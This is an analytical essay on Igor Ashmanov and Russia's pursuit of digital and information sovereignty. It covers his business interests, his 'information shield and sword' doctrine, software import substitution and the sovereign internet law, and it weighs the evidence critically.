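# Igor Ashmanov on Digital and Technological Sovereignty for Russia

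## Who Igor Ashmanov is and what Russia means by digital sovereignty

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Presidential Human Rights Council, which advises Russia's president on civil society and human rights. He has long advocated digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the networks, software, data and online services its people depend on. Since at least 2013 he has argued that Russia cannot stay independent while it relies on Western search engines, platforms and software. He now extends the argument to artificial intelligence. In Накануне.RU's *Ашманов* (2026), a July interview, he said that Russia will not catch up with the United States in this field and needs "asymmetric" moves.

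### From a spelling checker to social-media monitoring

Ashmanov comes from a family of mathematicians. He graduated in abstract algebra from Moscow State University in 1983 and went to work in the artificial intelligence department of a Moscow computing centre. In 1987 he joined the team writing ORFO, a Russian spelling checker. Around the time of the attempted coup in August 1991, most of the developers, including the team leader, left for the United States. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and in 1994 Microsoft chose it for the Russian edition of Office. In his first big success, Russians thus depended on an American program that in turn depended on Moscow for its Russian spelling checker.

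In 1999, after a few years making electronic dictionaries, he moved to Rambler, a web portal with its own search engine. It was one of the main sites of the early Runet, the part of the internet that is in Russian or based in Russia. He ran software development and became chief operating officer in 2001. Rambler changed hands three times in his year and a half at the company, and none of the new owners showed interest in developing the search engine. He left in May 2001 and later wrote a book about his time there, *Life Inside a Bubble*.

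The same year, he founded Ashmanov & Partners, which helps clients' websites rank higher in search results and sells other online marketing. It had more than 300 employees by 2017. In 2005, Ashmanov founded Nanosemantics, a maker of chatbots and speech software, with Natalya Kaspersky, whom he had married in 2001. Kribrum followed in 2010 as a joint project of Ashmanov & Partners and InfoWatch, which Natalya Kaspersky heads. Kribrum collects and analyses what people write on social media. Companies first bought the service to see what customers thought of their brands.

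### Party, campaign and council

Ashmanov began to take on more public roles in the 2010s. Biographies list him as co-chair of the nationalist Great Fatherland Party from June 2012, and as a member of several official working groups on the digital economy. One of them, attached to the presidential administration, had a subgroup called "Internet + sovereignty"; its leader was Igor Shchyogolev, a Kremlin aide until 2018. Another was in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Ashmanov has also lectured on social networks and information warfare at the military academy of the General Staff. In March 2014 the Ukrainian company that carried his name changed it to avoid association with him, because he openly backed Russia's side in eastern Ukraine.

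Ashmanov's part in Vladimir Putin's election campaigns is better documented, mostly by opponents. OpenSanctions' *Igor Stanislavovich ASHMANOV*, an entry in a database that pools many governments' sanctions lists, reproduces a Swiss listing that calls him a "confidant" of Putin in the 2018 campaign. The French version goes further and places him in Putin's close entourage. Both descriptions seem to be translations of the title of a formal Russian role, the candidate's authorised representative, who campaigns publicly for the candidate. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, uses that term and lists Ashmanov in the role in both 2018 and 2024. The role is evidence of public loyalty, but it is little help in judging whether Putin listens to him.

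Switzerland has sanctioned Ashmanov, whom its government accuses of justifying the invasion of Ukraine, spreading disinformation about the war and calling for tighter wartime censorship. Others, including the European Union and Ukraine, have also sanctioned him.

A presidential decree created the Human Rights Council in 2004, and it has around 60 members, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025). In October 2019 the Kremlin dismissed its chairman, Mikhail Fedotov, and four members, including human rights group head Pavel Chikov and political analyst Ekaterina Schulmann. Valery Fadeyev, of the ruling United Russia party, replaced Fedotov and is still chairman. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the council was now "first and foremost a presidential council, and only then a human rights council".

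On 24 November 2026 Putin removed four more council members, including the film director Alexander Sokurov (RT, *Путин исключил режиссёра Сокурова и адвоката Ряховского из состава СПЧ*, 2026). Ashmanov kept his place, and six days later he told the press that the council's annual meeting with Putin would be on 11 December (Коммерсантъ, *Путин встретится с СПЧ 11 декабря*, 2026). Membership gives him a title that newspapers quote and a yearly meeting with the president, but no vote on policy. With people like Chikov gone, few of his colleagues are likely to press him on what his proposals would do to free speech.

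### What he and his wife have to sell

Some of Ashmanov's firms would gain from a preference for Russian technology, and some already have. Kribrum took investment from a communications ministry fund in 2016. According to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, it also received a grant from the Ministry of Digital Development in 2022 for a system that identifies "destructive" behaviour by social-media users. Nanosemantics joined a project for an open Russian voice assistant that received 300 million roubles from a state technology programme in 2019. In March 2022 its speech recognition entered the official register of Russian software, which Russian public buyers must consult before they turn to a foreign product. ORFO, a spelling checker that a Kribrum subsidiary now publishes, could also benefit, since a Russian office suite that replaced Microsoft's would need one. The marketing business has less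 to gain, because it can earn fees whether people use a Russian search engine or an American one.

The clearest beneficiary is InfoWatch, the company of his wife, Natalya Kaspersky. According to HSE, a Moscow university where she heads a joint department, InfoWatch develops information security products for organisations. Two 2022 decrees reserved much of the market for such products for Russian sellers. Ляпичев (2024) summarised both for an industry body in *Цифровая суверенизация средств защиты информации*. Decree 166 stops certain customers from buying foreign software for critical infrastructure without official approval. From 1 January 2025, Decree 250 forbids operators of such infrastructure to use security tools from countries that Russia classes as unfriendly.

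Natalya Kaspersky has also been involved in policy. She led the information security committee of Domestic Software, the Russian developers' association, under the state's digital economy programme. The committee's priorities included common standards for the Russian security industry, according to InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'*. She has since become head of the association.

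This should count against Ashmanov's advice where a listener has to take his word for something, such as whether a Russian product is good enough or whether customers can switch by a given date. It should count for much less where others can check. In TASS's *Russian tech sphere grows since 2022*, Natalya Kaspersky recalled that when foreign IT companies left, some Russian clients lost their data and other businesses came to a halt. She has strong commercial reasons to tell that story, but the departures are well attested. *Технологический суверенитет в развитии цифровой экономики России*, by the HSE economists Fedyunina and Simachev (2025), also describes many foreign suppliers and products leaving the market under sanctions.

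Ashmanov's claims can be true even if he profits from them. Isolation would also hurt some of his business interests, because it rules out the kind of work Nanosemantics has done for Ford's Russian branch, the programming contests it has run with Microsoft and the medical system it has built with an American start-up.

If Russia is exposed to foreign vendors who can leave or be ordered to leave, it could use open-source software, buy from suppliers in several countries, stockpile spare parts, or make customers buy Russian products. The exposure alone does not show which response is best, and Ashmanov's household earns money from the last one. An argument for compulsory Russian products therefore needs its own evidence on price and quality, from someone who does not sell them.

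### Four terms and one messenger

Russian officials and commentators often use "sovereignty" for several things at once. Digital sovereignty, as defined above, is the power to set and enforce the rules for networks, software, data and services. Information sovereignty, Ashmanov's earlier and wider term, also includes control over what information and ideology circulate in the country. His images of an "information shield" and an "information sword" are part of this concept. Technological sovereignty is the ability to make or maintain critical technology without foreign permission or supply. Import substitution is the policy of replacing foreign products with domestic ones, and a government can pursue it for years without achieving any of these forms of sovereignty.

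A Russian company might own a messenger app but run it on imported servers. If the company answers to Russian courts and keeps its messages in Moscow, the state has a good deal of digital sovereignty over the app. If officials can also have channels removed, the state has some information sovereignty. Import substitution has succeeded for the app, because users have left a foreign one, but failed for the servers. Russia lacks technological sovereignty here because someone abroad decides whether it can replace the servers when they wear out. Conversely, a country could build all its own servers while its citizens read and argue on a site controlled from California.

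A similar case came up in July 2026, when Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's committee on information policy, said in an interview that Russia had completed its digital sovereignty and that a national messenger had been the "last brick" (Теляшев 2026, *Депутат Госдумы*). In the same answer he complained that Apple was behaving aggressively towards the messenger. Because the messenger has to reach its users through an American company's phones, it is sovereign in the first sense at most.

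Federal statistics on app ownership would not show the same gap in the wider economy. Федюнина и Симачев found that Russian businesses still wanted digital technology after 2022 and replaced lost suppliers with alternative ones. This kept firms running but shifted some of their dependence to the new suppliers.

### The official Russian idea

The state's own concept is older than the phrase. Litvinenko (2021), in *Re‐Defining Borders Online*, traced it through Russian strategy papers on information policy from 1999 to 2017 and the papers behind the 2019 sovereign internet law, then checked her reading in interviews with five experts. She identified three elements:

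- **Control of data.** The state filters content and requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country.
- **Control of infrastructure.** The state protects Russian software makers and has internet providers install equipment with which it can monitor, reroute and block traffic.
- **Promotion abroad.** Russia presses its own ideas about internet governance on other countries.

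In 1999 the Russian government still hoped to "join the family of technologically and economically developed countries". A year later, in its first information security doctrine, it wrote that Russia needed technological independence. Around 2013 its emphasis shifted from the economic promise of a global internet to the danger of relying on Western technology. By 2016 it was presenting import substitution as part of the country's defence against "information weapons".

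Litvinenko points out that Western governments worried first about cybersecurity, the safety of cables, power stations and computers, while Russian doctrine focuses on information security, which concerns content above all. In the Russian view, controlling the equipment is a way to control what passes through it. The EU's version of digital sovereignty is based on the ability of people and societies to decide for themselves how they use technology. When Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, defined the term in 2019, she explicitly ruled out both protectionism and censorship. Litvinenko concedes that the European idea is vaguer than the Russian one.

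The reasons for the timing of the change are open to dispute. Officials pointed to foreign threats, and in 2019 they named the United States. Litvinenko thinks domestic politics mattered more, particularly the street protests over the 2011 parliamentary election, which people organised largely online. The timing fits and her experts agreed, but five interviews are thin evidence for a government's motives, and the two explanations can both be true. *Russia’s Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (2022), published by the German foreign-policy institute DGAP three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attributed two goals to the leadership, technological independence and information control, and tied them to both conflict with the West and a crisis of legitimacy at home.

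Current official language still includes both goals. At a session recorded in Global Digital Forum's *Digital Sovereignty*, Eldar Gaifutdinov of the presidential administration defined digital sovereignty as a state's ability to manage its own infrastructure, data transmission and technologies and to regulate the digital space, so that it depends less on foreign solutions. He listed its main parts, including domestic software, personal data, workforce training and protecting citizens from "unlawful information", which belongs to information sovereignty by the definitions used here. Officials from Algeria, Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of the Congo took part, and Gaifutdinov offered to share Russia's experience, which is the promotion abroad that Litvinenko described.

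The strategy papers she read largely did not single out dependence on global online platforms as a problem, although the subject was already prominent in Russian public debate by 2021. Ashmanov had made foreign search engines and social networks central to his case years earlier.

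## His argument that a state without control of information loses its independence

In 2013 Ashmanov spoke at iForum, the largest internet conference in Ukraine, about what a government must control if it wants to stay independent. The fullest account in English is *Russia's Ashmanov doctrine*, which Marta Barandiy wrote for Euromaidan Press around the time of a rally for Putin in March 2018. Barandiy has a doctorate in international law and founded Promote Ukraine, a Brussels advocacy group that published the same text. She opposes Ashmanov, calls him a supporter of conspiracy theories and regards his ideas as an excuse for Russian interference abroad. Her lists of what he proposed are concrete and fit what he has told friendlier audiences. Her summaries of his wider beliefs, such as the idea that free speech serves a plan for world government from Washington, need more caution because she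 supports them with few quotations from him.

### From planted stories to lost sovereignty

Ashmanov argues that foreign powers break a country's sovereignty "primarily through the dissemination of information" and afterwards through the "substitution of ideology". Presumably, hostile stories first turn people against their government, and then foreign beliefs replace the ones that held the country together. He had already studied the first stage in 2012, when he used rumours about the Patriarch of the Russian Orthodox Church to explain how *vbrosy*, stories planted on social media to stir people up, spread differently from ordinary news.

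Ashmanov also argues that whoever owns search engines and social networks can influence what spreads, since a search engine ranks pages and a social network can close accounts. He therefore wants the state to secure the entire technological chain through which information circulates inside the country. Without it, he warned, "you may lose ordinary sovereignty", meaning that the country may cease to be an independent state.

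In 2013 he also published a definition of digital sovereignty as the state's right "to determine its information policy independently, manage infrastructure, resources, ensure information security". Boiakova (2022), in *Political Implications of Assertions of Digital Sovereignty in Russian Strategic Planning Documents*, calls this the most discussed definition in Russian scholarship and notes that he uses "digital" and "information" sovereignty interchangeably. As a result, evidence that Russia needs its own servers can be mistaken for evidence that it needs an official ideology.

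By October 2021 he was making the case more plainly. According to Patriarchia.ru's *Цензура в медиа и суверенный Интернет* (2021), a report of a panel at a church media festival, he said that digital sovereignty rests on the state's right to decide what happens in its digital space. He believed Americans still controlled much of Russia's. He cited China as an example, where people use domestic messengers and social networks, and considered the social network VKontakte and the projects of the search company Yandex a start for Russia.

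### How much of the idea is his

Barandiy credits Ashmanov with developing the concept of Russian information sovereignty and reports that Russian media call him the "ideologist" of the country's 2016 Information Security Doctrine. Efremov's legal study *Формирование концепции информационного суверенитета государства* (2017) does not mention him. It traces the debate back to the 1980s, when developing countries feared that foreign broadcasting would erode their cultures and developed countries thought the free flow of information strengthened their sovereignty. Among Russians, it cites a lawyer who wrote about the internet and state sovereignty in 1999 and a political scientist who defined information sovereignty in 2011.

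Soviet officials had held similar views. In *Conspiracy Theories and Sovereignization of Digital Platforms in Russia*, Kiriya recalls that the Soviet representative on the MacBride report, an international study of world communication, thought it too mild about "cultural invasion". The term "digital sovereignty" was already in official use before the iForum talk. In 2012 Ruslan Gattarov, who chaired an official commission on the information society, used it for infrastructure that would keep the Russian internet running in an emergency, according to Jaitner and Rantapelkonen in *Russian Struggle for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2013).

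Ashmanov was thus a populariser, who contributed two images and an inventory to go with them. He may have influenced the 2016 doctrine, but Barandiy offers no evidence beyond the label, and the 2000 doctrine had already called for technological independence when Ashmanov was working at Rambler.

### The shield and the sword

The information shield is everything that protects a country from outside influence, and the information sword is everything with which it acts on the information space of others, in order to "undermine the informational sovereignty of the enemy". Barandiy gives the parts of each. Sorting them by whether they concern technology or opinion makes the structure easier to see:

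| | Mainly technology | Both | Mainly opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shield** | Widespread computing; national software and antivirus programs; national payment systems | National search engines and social networks; legislation | A national ideology; a good image at home and abroad |
| **Sword** | None | Ministries, departments and cyber troops for information work; laws against hackers, instigators of revolutions and unwelcome content | Propaganda and media for foreign audiences; films, music and brands that can undermine a foreign government; state ideas spread through news, social networks and Wikipedia; praise of one's own country and discredit of its enemies |

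Nearly all the technology is defensive. A national payment system keeps shops open if foreign card companies leave, but it does not influence people's opinions. One could accept the payment system and antivirus programs while rejecting the national ideology, but Ashmanov does not separate them. He puts ideology at the core of information sovereignty and treats the rest as its protection.

The laws on the sword list look out of place, since a government can enforce them only at home. Punishing the instigators of a revolution is a weapon against a foreign enemy only if foreigners are behind the revolution, as Ashmanov more or less assumes in his first premise.

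Another Russian writer, M. M. Kucheryavy, later divided information sovereignty in a similar way. In Efremov's summary, "digital" sovereignty requires domestic equipment, search engines, social networks and payment systems; "mental" sovereignty requires a national idea and an educated public; and "power" sovereignty requires a patriotic elite, pro-state media and a government that people trust. His list is similar enough to Ashmanov's to suggest borrowing, or at least shared ideas. Trust in the government and a well-educated public are useful additions because a state cannot create them simply by issuing orders.

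### Digital colonisation

In November 2018 Ashmanov gave a talk on Den-TV, a nationalist online channel, about a new round of the digital colonisation of Russia. Digital colonisation is his term for a country's dependence on technology that another country controls. Unlike his iForum argument, the argument from dependence does not require an attacker who plants stories and promotes a rival ideology, because a foreign supplier can leave for reasons unrelated to Russian opinion.

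The argument about technological dependence is the better of the two because outsiders can check who makes a program, who can switch it off and how long replacing it would take, whereas an "information war" is hard to tell apart from ordinary foreign journalism or Russians' own complaints. But it also supports fewer conclusions, since dependence on foreign databases is a reason to have other databases, not a state ideology.

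Users' consent weakens the colonial comparison. Kiriya quotes Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, as saying in 2020 that "technological enslavement" had replaced the old kind, and that the internet was a digital Gulag whose inmates had all come of their own free will. Colonial powers took territory by force, whereas Russians who used Google could have used Yandex. By the figure Kiriya cites, Google still had more than half of the Russian search market in 2021. Ashmanov's best answer would be that sensible individual choices can still leave the country exposed, since no single user has a reason to think about what happens if everyone's supplier leaves at once. That is a real problem, but "colonisation" is a misleading name for it because it presents users' preference as a defeat.

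### Channels and belief

Owning a channel does settle who gets to speak on it, and on that point Ashmanov's second premise holds up well. In July 2020 Google blocked the YouTube account of Tsargrad, a Russian nationalist broadcaster. Dmitry Magonya, a lawyer who shared the 2021 panel with Ashmanov, complained that Tsargrad at first had no chance even to argue its case on equal terms. Russian courts have also had little success against Google. Kiriya reports that by October 2024 they had fined it two undecillion roubles, far more than the world's annual output, for refusing to restore the accounts of RT and other state media, but Google has not paid.

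Ashmanov's argument is much weaker on what people believe. Opening a session on information war at the Moscow Economic Forum, *Инфовойны* (2023), Alexei Chadaev argued that Western strategists had learned from the Soviet Union's fall that the country lost in the minds of its leaders and people while its military strength was intact. Chadaev means this as a warning, and it supports Ashmanov's view that belief can decide a state's fate. But the Soviet state had a monopoly on newspapers, television and publishing, and controlled information about as thoroughly as any large state has, yet its leaders and people still stopped believing in it.

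The next speaker, Semyon Uralov, who also sees Russia as the target of a Western campaign, said that clumsy state propaganda and a lack of feedback from society had worsened the political crisis in Belarus. He described four sources that shape what a person thinks: family and friends, colleagues, new media and the traditional press. He claimed that people become certain of something when all four agree. He gave no data for this, but if he is even roughly right, a government that owns every platform would still have to persuade people's families and friends.

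The evidence from Russian television is mixed. The Media and Journalism Research Center (2025) found that viewing surged after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as the Kremlin used broadcasting to promote its account of events. State channels still seem able to draw an audience in a crisis, but viewers may not trust what they watch. Around 2012 Vladimir Pozner, one of the country's best-known presenters, said that he did not trust the news on the federal channels because it was politically biased, and according to Jaitner and Rantapelkonen his audience approved.

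Planted stories may also be weaker than the first premise requires. According to Barandiy, *vbrosy* spread at enormous speed and people soon forget them. A series of them could cause a government short-term trouble. It is less clear how they would create a new ideology, and her summary of the talk does not explain how.

Ashmanov replies that channels were never supposed to be enough. A government must also give its citizens an ideology to believe in, which the shield then protects. On this view, the Soviet Union had the channels but let its ideology decay. That may be so, but it makes his argument depend less on engineering, where he is an expert, and more on a task at which the Russian state has struggled. Pomerantsev, in *Information Sovereignty*, found that the National Security Strategy of 2021 stressed ideology more than before and listed Russian values ranging from dignity and freedoms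 to collectivism and patriotism. Eight years after Ashmanov's talk, it was still hard to pin down what this ideology meant.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a possible counterexample to Ashmanov's conclusion. In 2021 most Russian searches went through an American company, yet within months the Kremlin defied every major Western government by invading, which is how a state that makes its own decisions acts. Ashmanov only said that a state *may* lose its sovereignty, so one case cannot refute him, and he could point out that the government blocked several foreign platforms once the war began. Western Europe is harder for him to explain. According to Barandiy, he says Western states have no information sovereignty. If France is nevertheless independent, a country can be independent without information sovereignty. If he would answer that France is not independent, he needs some test of independence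 other than who owns its search engine, or his argument is true by definition.

### Protection from whom

In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American internet companies had been giving the US National Security Agency information about their foreign users. Sergei Zheleznyak, a deputy speaker of the Duma, responded with a plan to make such companies keep their servers under Russian jurisdiction, and called it a defence of "digital sovereignty". Vladimir Frolov (2013), who ran a government relations firm, answered in *Digital Sovereignty Is the Right to Spy on Citizens* that the real aim was to identify Russians behind their accounts and watch them in real time, or to create legal grounds for forcing the companies out. He thought it reasonable to restrict foreign cloud services at sensitive government agencies, but argued that it was not the government's job to "protect" what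 a private person chose to share with Gmail.

Frolov was writing about Zheleznyak, but his objection also applies to Ashmanov's definition, which gives rights to the state and none to the citizen. Later laws justified much of this concern. Kiriya writes that the Yarovaya laws of 2016 require internet providers to store users' data in Russia and hand it to the security services on demand. Gosztonyi (2024), in *Cyber Gulag and Digital Iron Curtain*, describes internet sovereignty in Russia as largely the censorship and monitoring of the country's own people.

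Ashmanov's answer, so far as he has given one, is that somebody already controls the space and it should be Russia. Magonya said more bluntly on the 2021 panel that every democracy has censorship in the broad sense, and that if a people's own state does not provide it, a foreign state will impose its own.

This is a fair point for some Russians. Gattarov worried that outsiders could use the contents of a Gmail account for blackmail or economic espionage, and an official or a weapons engineer should worry about that. But a private critic of the government has less to fear from an American agency, which can read her email but cannot send the police to her flat in Moscow. Moving her data to Russia may keep that agency out, but it exposes the data to a government that can prosecute and imprison her. Jaitner and Rantapelkonen point out that the doctrine of 2000 listed restrictions by federal or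 local authorities on citizens' right to information among the internal threats to the country. Ashmanov's shield does not address that threat. Its "legislation" part could have done so if he had meant laws that limit what the security services may collect.

### A shield for one side only

Barandiy mainly argues that the doctrine is a double standard, because Russia protects its own sovereignty by interfering with everyone else's. She agrees with Ashmanov on one point. He said the laws that apply to abuses in real life should also apply to information, and she would like states to negotiate rules on information attacks. He has sounded less interested in law on other occasions, such as the 2018 rally, where he told the crowd that Russia was "a warring country".

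He cannot easily hold both positions. If information attacks are an abuse that law should forbid, Russia has to give up its own, and if they are a normal part of conflict between states, Russia has no special grievance when Americans use them. The Russian government has the same difficulty. Its 2011 draft international convention, which Jaitner and Rantapelkonen discuss, would give every state the right to develop its information space without external interference, and films meant to undermine a foreign government's legitimacy are external interference.

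The combination is coherent advice for a government that trusts nobody, and that coherence worries foreign defence analysts. Kukkola (2020) argued in *The Russian sovereign Internet* that a closed national network would let Russia defend itself better than open countries can and attack them through proxies from behind its borders. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also expected that feeling safe at home could make the Kremlin more assertive in cyber operations abroad, but added that isolation might weaken the security of Russia's own networks. If either is right, other countries have reason to treat even the defensive half of Ashmanov's programme as a threat and to respond in kind.

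### Many sovereign internets

Ashmanov predicted that the internet would collapse into "many sovereign Internets" as each state nationalised its own part to filter it. He said small countries would be unable to build full information sovereignty and would have to cooperate with large ones. He argued that Russia could not give up being a superpower, because "it is too big and it has too many nuclear weapons", and that small countries could unite with it.

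Ashmanov has been largely right about where internet control was heading. In 2013 he had a precedent in China, which was already blocking Facebook and Twitter, but Russia was still fairly open. Zavadskaya (2026), in *Russia’s new digital authoritarianism*, describes how the Russian state moved from blocking individual websites to controlling access at the network level through the shutdowns and restrictions of 2025 and 2026. She adds that Russia exports its censorship methods and equipment, mainly to countries that cooperate closely with it, which gives some support to the idea that small states gather around large ones.

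The collapse has not happened, though. Most countries still share one network and many of the same American platforms. Kiriya, writing more than three years into the war, called even Russia a "leaky fortress" in which Google was among the ten most visited sites. Ashmanov told the 2021 panel that the "sovereign internet" was a myth and that the 2019 law of that name was meant to stop foreigners from cutting Russia off. This is consistent with his 2013 position only if he used "sovereign internet" in 2013 to mean a network that the state filters, and in 2021 to mean one with no connection to the rest of the internet.

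The part about small states has a deeper problem. A Central Asian ministry that replaces American software with Russian software still relies on technology that another country controls, and Ashmanov calls this digital colonisation when it happens to Russia. Efremov distinguishes a sovereignty of borders, which keeps foreign technology out, from a sovereignty of expansion, which spreads a state's own technology and standards to others. A large state can pursue both, to its partners' disadvantage. In 2016 Karine Minasyan, an official of the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that Russia leads, complained that Russia had restricted public purchases of software from the other members. It seems they were expected to be part of Russia's digital space but could not sell much to its government. Utkin (2026), in *The Central Asian Region as an Object of Digital Colonization*, argues that digital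 dependence leaves the region's states more vulnerable and less able to act independently, and that they need their own technology and a common regional strategy.

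## Russian software, a separable internet and limits on foreign platforms

Much of what Ashmanov included in the information shield in 2013 has since become Russian policy. The government has pushed Russian organisations towards domestic software, given itself central control over internet traffic, and driven out most of the large foreign social networks, video sites, messengers and search engines.

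### Replacing foreign software and hardware

Import substitution works mainly through purchasing rules. The software register applies to public buyers, and the two 2022 decrees apply to operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Internet Governance Project, an American research group, the 2015 National Security Strategy was the first to treat reliance on imported software and hardware explicitly as a security problem. The government began import substitution with state bodies and later turned to companies and private individuals.

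Ashmanov had called for national software two years before that strategy, and his best evidence came in 2022 from the national payment system, which was also on his 2013 list. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country because domestic payments had run through a national system since 2015. Payments are a favourable case, though, because the state could order every bank to join and customers hardly noticed the change. A factory that replaces its design software, by contrast, has to retrain its engineers and convert years of files.

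How far the replacement has gone depends on what one counts. According to a federal project quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software*, 51.1% of organisations in key sectors had moved to Russian core and application software by the end of 2025. Officials have also spoken of moving up to 90% of production and management processes. Experts in Korus Consulting's *Импортозамещение — это не по любви, а по регуляторике* (2025) estimated that only about a quarter of companies' IT infrastructure was Russian. Korus installs business software, so it has a reason to stress how much work remains. But the figures can all be true, since a company may run Russian planning software on foreign servers.

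In April 2026 Anton Gorelkin, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, claimed that Russia was halfway to digital sovereignty, but www1.ru's *Russia is halfway to digital sovereignty, State Duma says* (2026) pointed out that millions of Russians still used Windows and macOS. Three months later the committee's chairman, Boyarsky, called digital sovereignty complete. Gorelkin was talking about the ability to develop technology without outside help, which is closer to technological sovereignty, while Boyarsky was talking about a messaging app. Neither said how he measured sovereignty. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in TASS's *Superiority of Russian services and proactive work* that the urgent need for domestic software had fallen by a factor of four in recent years. Without the starting figure, it is hard to know how much need is left.

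Buyers are less enthusiastic about Russian software than ministers are. According to the Korus article, state bodies are switching fastest because regulators require it, while private companies knowingly take the risk of staying with foreign products, partly because they lack Russian ones that do the same job. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that domestic software costs more than its Western counterparts and that foreign software still has a significant share in key industries. Olga Soldatkina, a researcher quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *Olga Soldatkina*, says a company can formally replace its software without modernising how it works.

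The reply that sensible individual choices can leave a whole country exposed was strong in 2013 but is weaker now, because these companies experienced the departures of 2022 and many still prefer the foreign product. Some may be short-sighted or may expect the state to rescue them. But they are best placed to compare the products, and they have no Russian software to sell.

Russia has done worse with hardware. Its best-known processors, Baikal and Elbrus, were designed in Russia but depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them, and TSMC stopped supplying Russia in 2022.

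The policy also needs engineers. Procurement rules can guarantee Russian companies customers, but they cannot stop programmers from leaving, and Russia was losing engineers before the war. DGAP warned in early 2022 that the turn towards security was destroying the conditions for a competitive IT sector, that several companies founded in Russia had moved their headquarters abroad, and that most IT students wanted to leave. Ashmanov has experienced this problem himself, having inherited ORFO when most of its developers emigrated.

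### A Dutch parent, open code and Chinese equipment

Ashmanov told the 2021 church media panel that Yandex's projects were a start for Russia. His example of a domestic alternative was foreign-owned at the time, through Yandex N.V., a parent company registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq in New York. But Yandex's staff, servers and users were mostly in Russia and its Russian business answered to Russian courts, so Moscow could impose its demands without owning shares. The Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024, after the war had made the old structure unworkable.

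If Yandex already counted in 2021, Ashmanov must be judging companies by who can give them orders. That test is sensible, but it changes the case against foreign platforms, because an American site that obeyed every Russian court order would pass it. The state seems to apply a similar test. *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (Peterstam, 2026) describes a gradual purge of the foreign platforms that Russia had been "unable to coerce or control".

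It is harder to say whether open-source software is sovereign. Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, builds on Linux, which programmers around the world write together and anyone may copy and alter. No foreign company can take back a copy that Russia already has, so in terms of permission alone, Astra is about as sovereign as software can be. But its developers still rely on outsiders for much of the new code and many of the security fixes. They also can't count on having a say in the project. In October 2024, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, its central component, removed about a dozen Russians as fellow maintainers, citing legal compliance. Russia could keep developing its copy alone if it had enough engineers to keep up.

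However, Moscow is now doing more than any foreign government to cut Russian programmers off from open-source code. Russian programmers use VPNs (virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through a server elsewhere) to reach foreign repositories, where developers store and share code. CNews' *Удар по своим. Блокировки VPN уничтожают российскую ИТ-отрасль* (2026) reported in June that VPN blocking had left programmers unable to reach these repositories. Ashmanov's shield includes both national software and control over what comes in from abroad, and here that control is damaging national software.

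Chinese equipment is the easiest of these cases to judge, because Ashmanov's term "digital colonisation" covers China as much as the United States. The Russia Program concludes that the drive for technological sovereignty has shifted Russia's dependence from the United States towards China.

Russia has good reason to buy Chinese servers this year, since Beijing has not joined the sanctions and Chinese suppliers have stayed, but it should still worry about depending on them. Ashmanov warned against relying on American companies in 2013, when they were selling freely in Russia. Russia's bargaining position may even be worse now, because a customer unhappy with a Chinese supplier can no longer easily switch to an American one. Ashmanov cited China as an example for its domestic platforms, and buying Chinese equipment does not bring Russia closer to having its own.

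### A law against being cut off

The sovereign internet law is a set of amendments to two older laws, on communications and on information. Putin signed it on 1 May 2019, and most of it took effect that November. According to *Sovereign Internet Law adopted* (Richter, 2019), its stated aim is to let the Russian part of the internet work independently in an emergency or under a foreign threat.

Internet providers must install equipment that uses deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself as well as its destination, so that an operator can recognise a particular service and slow or block it. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can manage that traffic centrally. The package also created a national copy of the domain name system, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. DGAP's *Deciphering Russia’s “Sovereign Internet Law”* judged that the amendments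 made it possible in theory to isolate the Russian network. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russia’s Sovereign Internet Law Will Kill Innovation* (2019) objected that the Kremlin was running the country like a corporation and had chosen a corporation's way of controlling the internet.

In 2021, Ashmanov defended the law as protection against foreigners who might cut Russia off. Events the following year came close to testing that argument. Days after the invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN, the California body that coordinates the domain name system, to revoke Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused. Two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, did stop serving Russian customers, but traffic moved to ordinary commercial alternatives and the Runet kept working.

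Roskomnadzor has also used the equipment for many other purposes. In March 2021, before the war and before Ashmanov spoke on the panel, it slowed Twitter across Russia because the company had not removed content as ordered. His account of the law's purpose may reflect what its drafters believed, but it omits the way Russians have actually seen the equipment used.

A new decree took effect on 1 March 2026 and runs until 2033. According to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, in Odessa Journal's *Foreign Intelligence Service*, a commission of the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the domestic security service (FSB) has the power to filter traffic, block sites and separate the Runet entirely if its stability is under threat. The service, which represents a party to the war, calls this preparation for isolation. Boyarsky, in Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*, calls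 the decree an update of the 2019 rules and denies any plan to disconnect from foreign services.

Boyarsky is probably right that nobody intends a permanent break. Sargis Darbinyan, a lawyer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, told The Insider that banks and foreign trade still need the global network. *The Great Russian Firewall*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the goal as "autarky", a self-contained online world that meets people's needs and keeps them from independent news. It calls a fully effective blackout unlikely.

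The state can get much of that effect by switching off connections locally and letting only approved sites through. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) relays a claim from a source of The Bell, a Russian business publication, that an FSB unit sent round a map of where to turn the internet off and that the government did not know why. In August 2026 the digital ministry asked hosting companies to keep sites that are on the official "white list" in separate blocks of IP addresses, according to Vedomosti's *Минцифры попросило выделить IP-адреса белого списка для борьбы с VPN* (2026). The ministry was trying to stop VPNs, which presumably hide among approved sites by renting servers from the same hosts.

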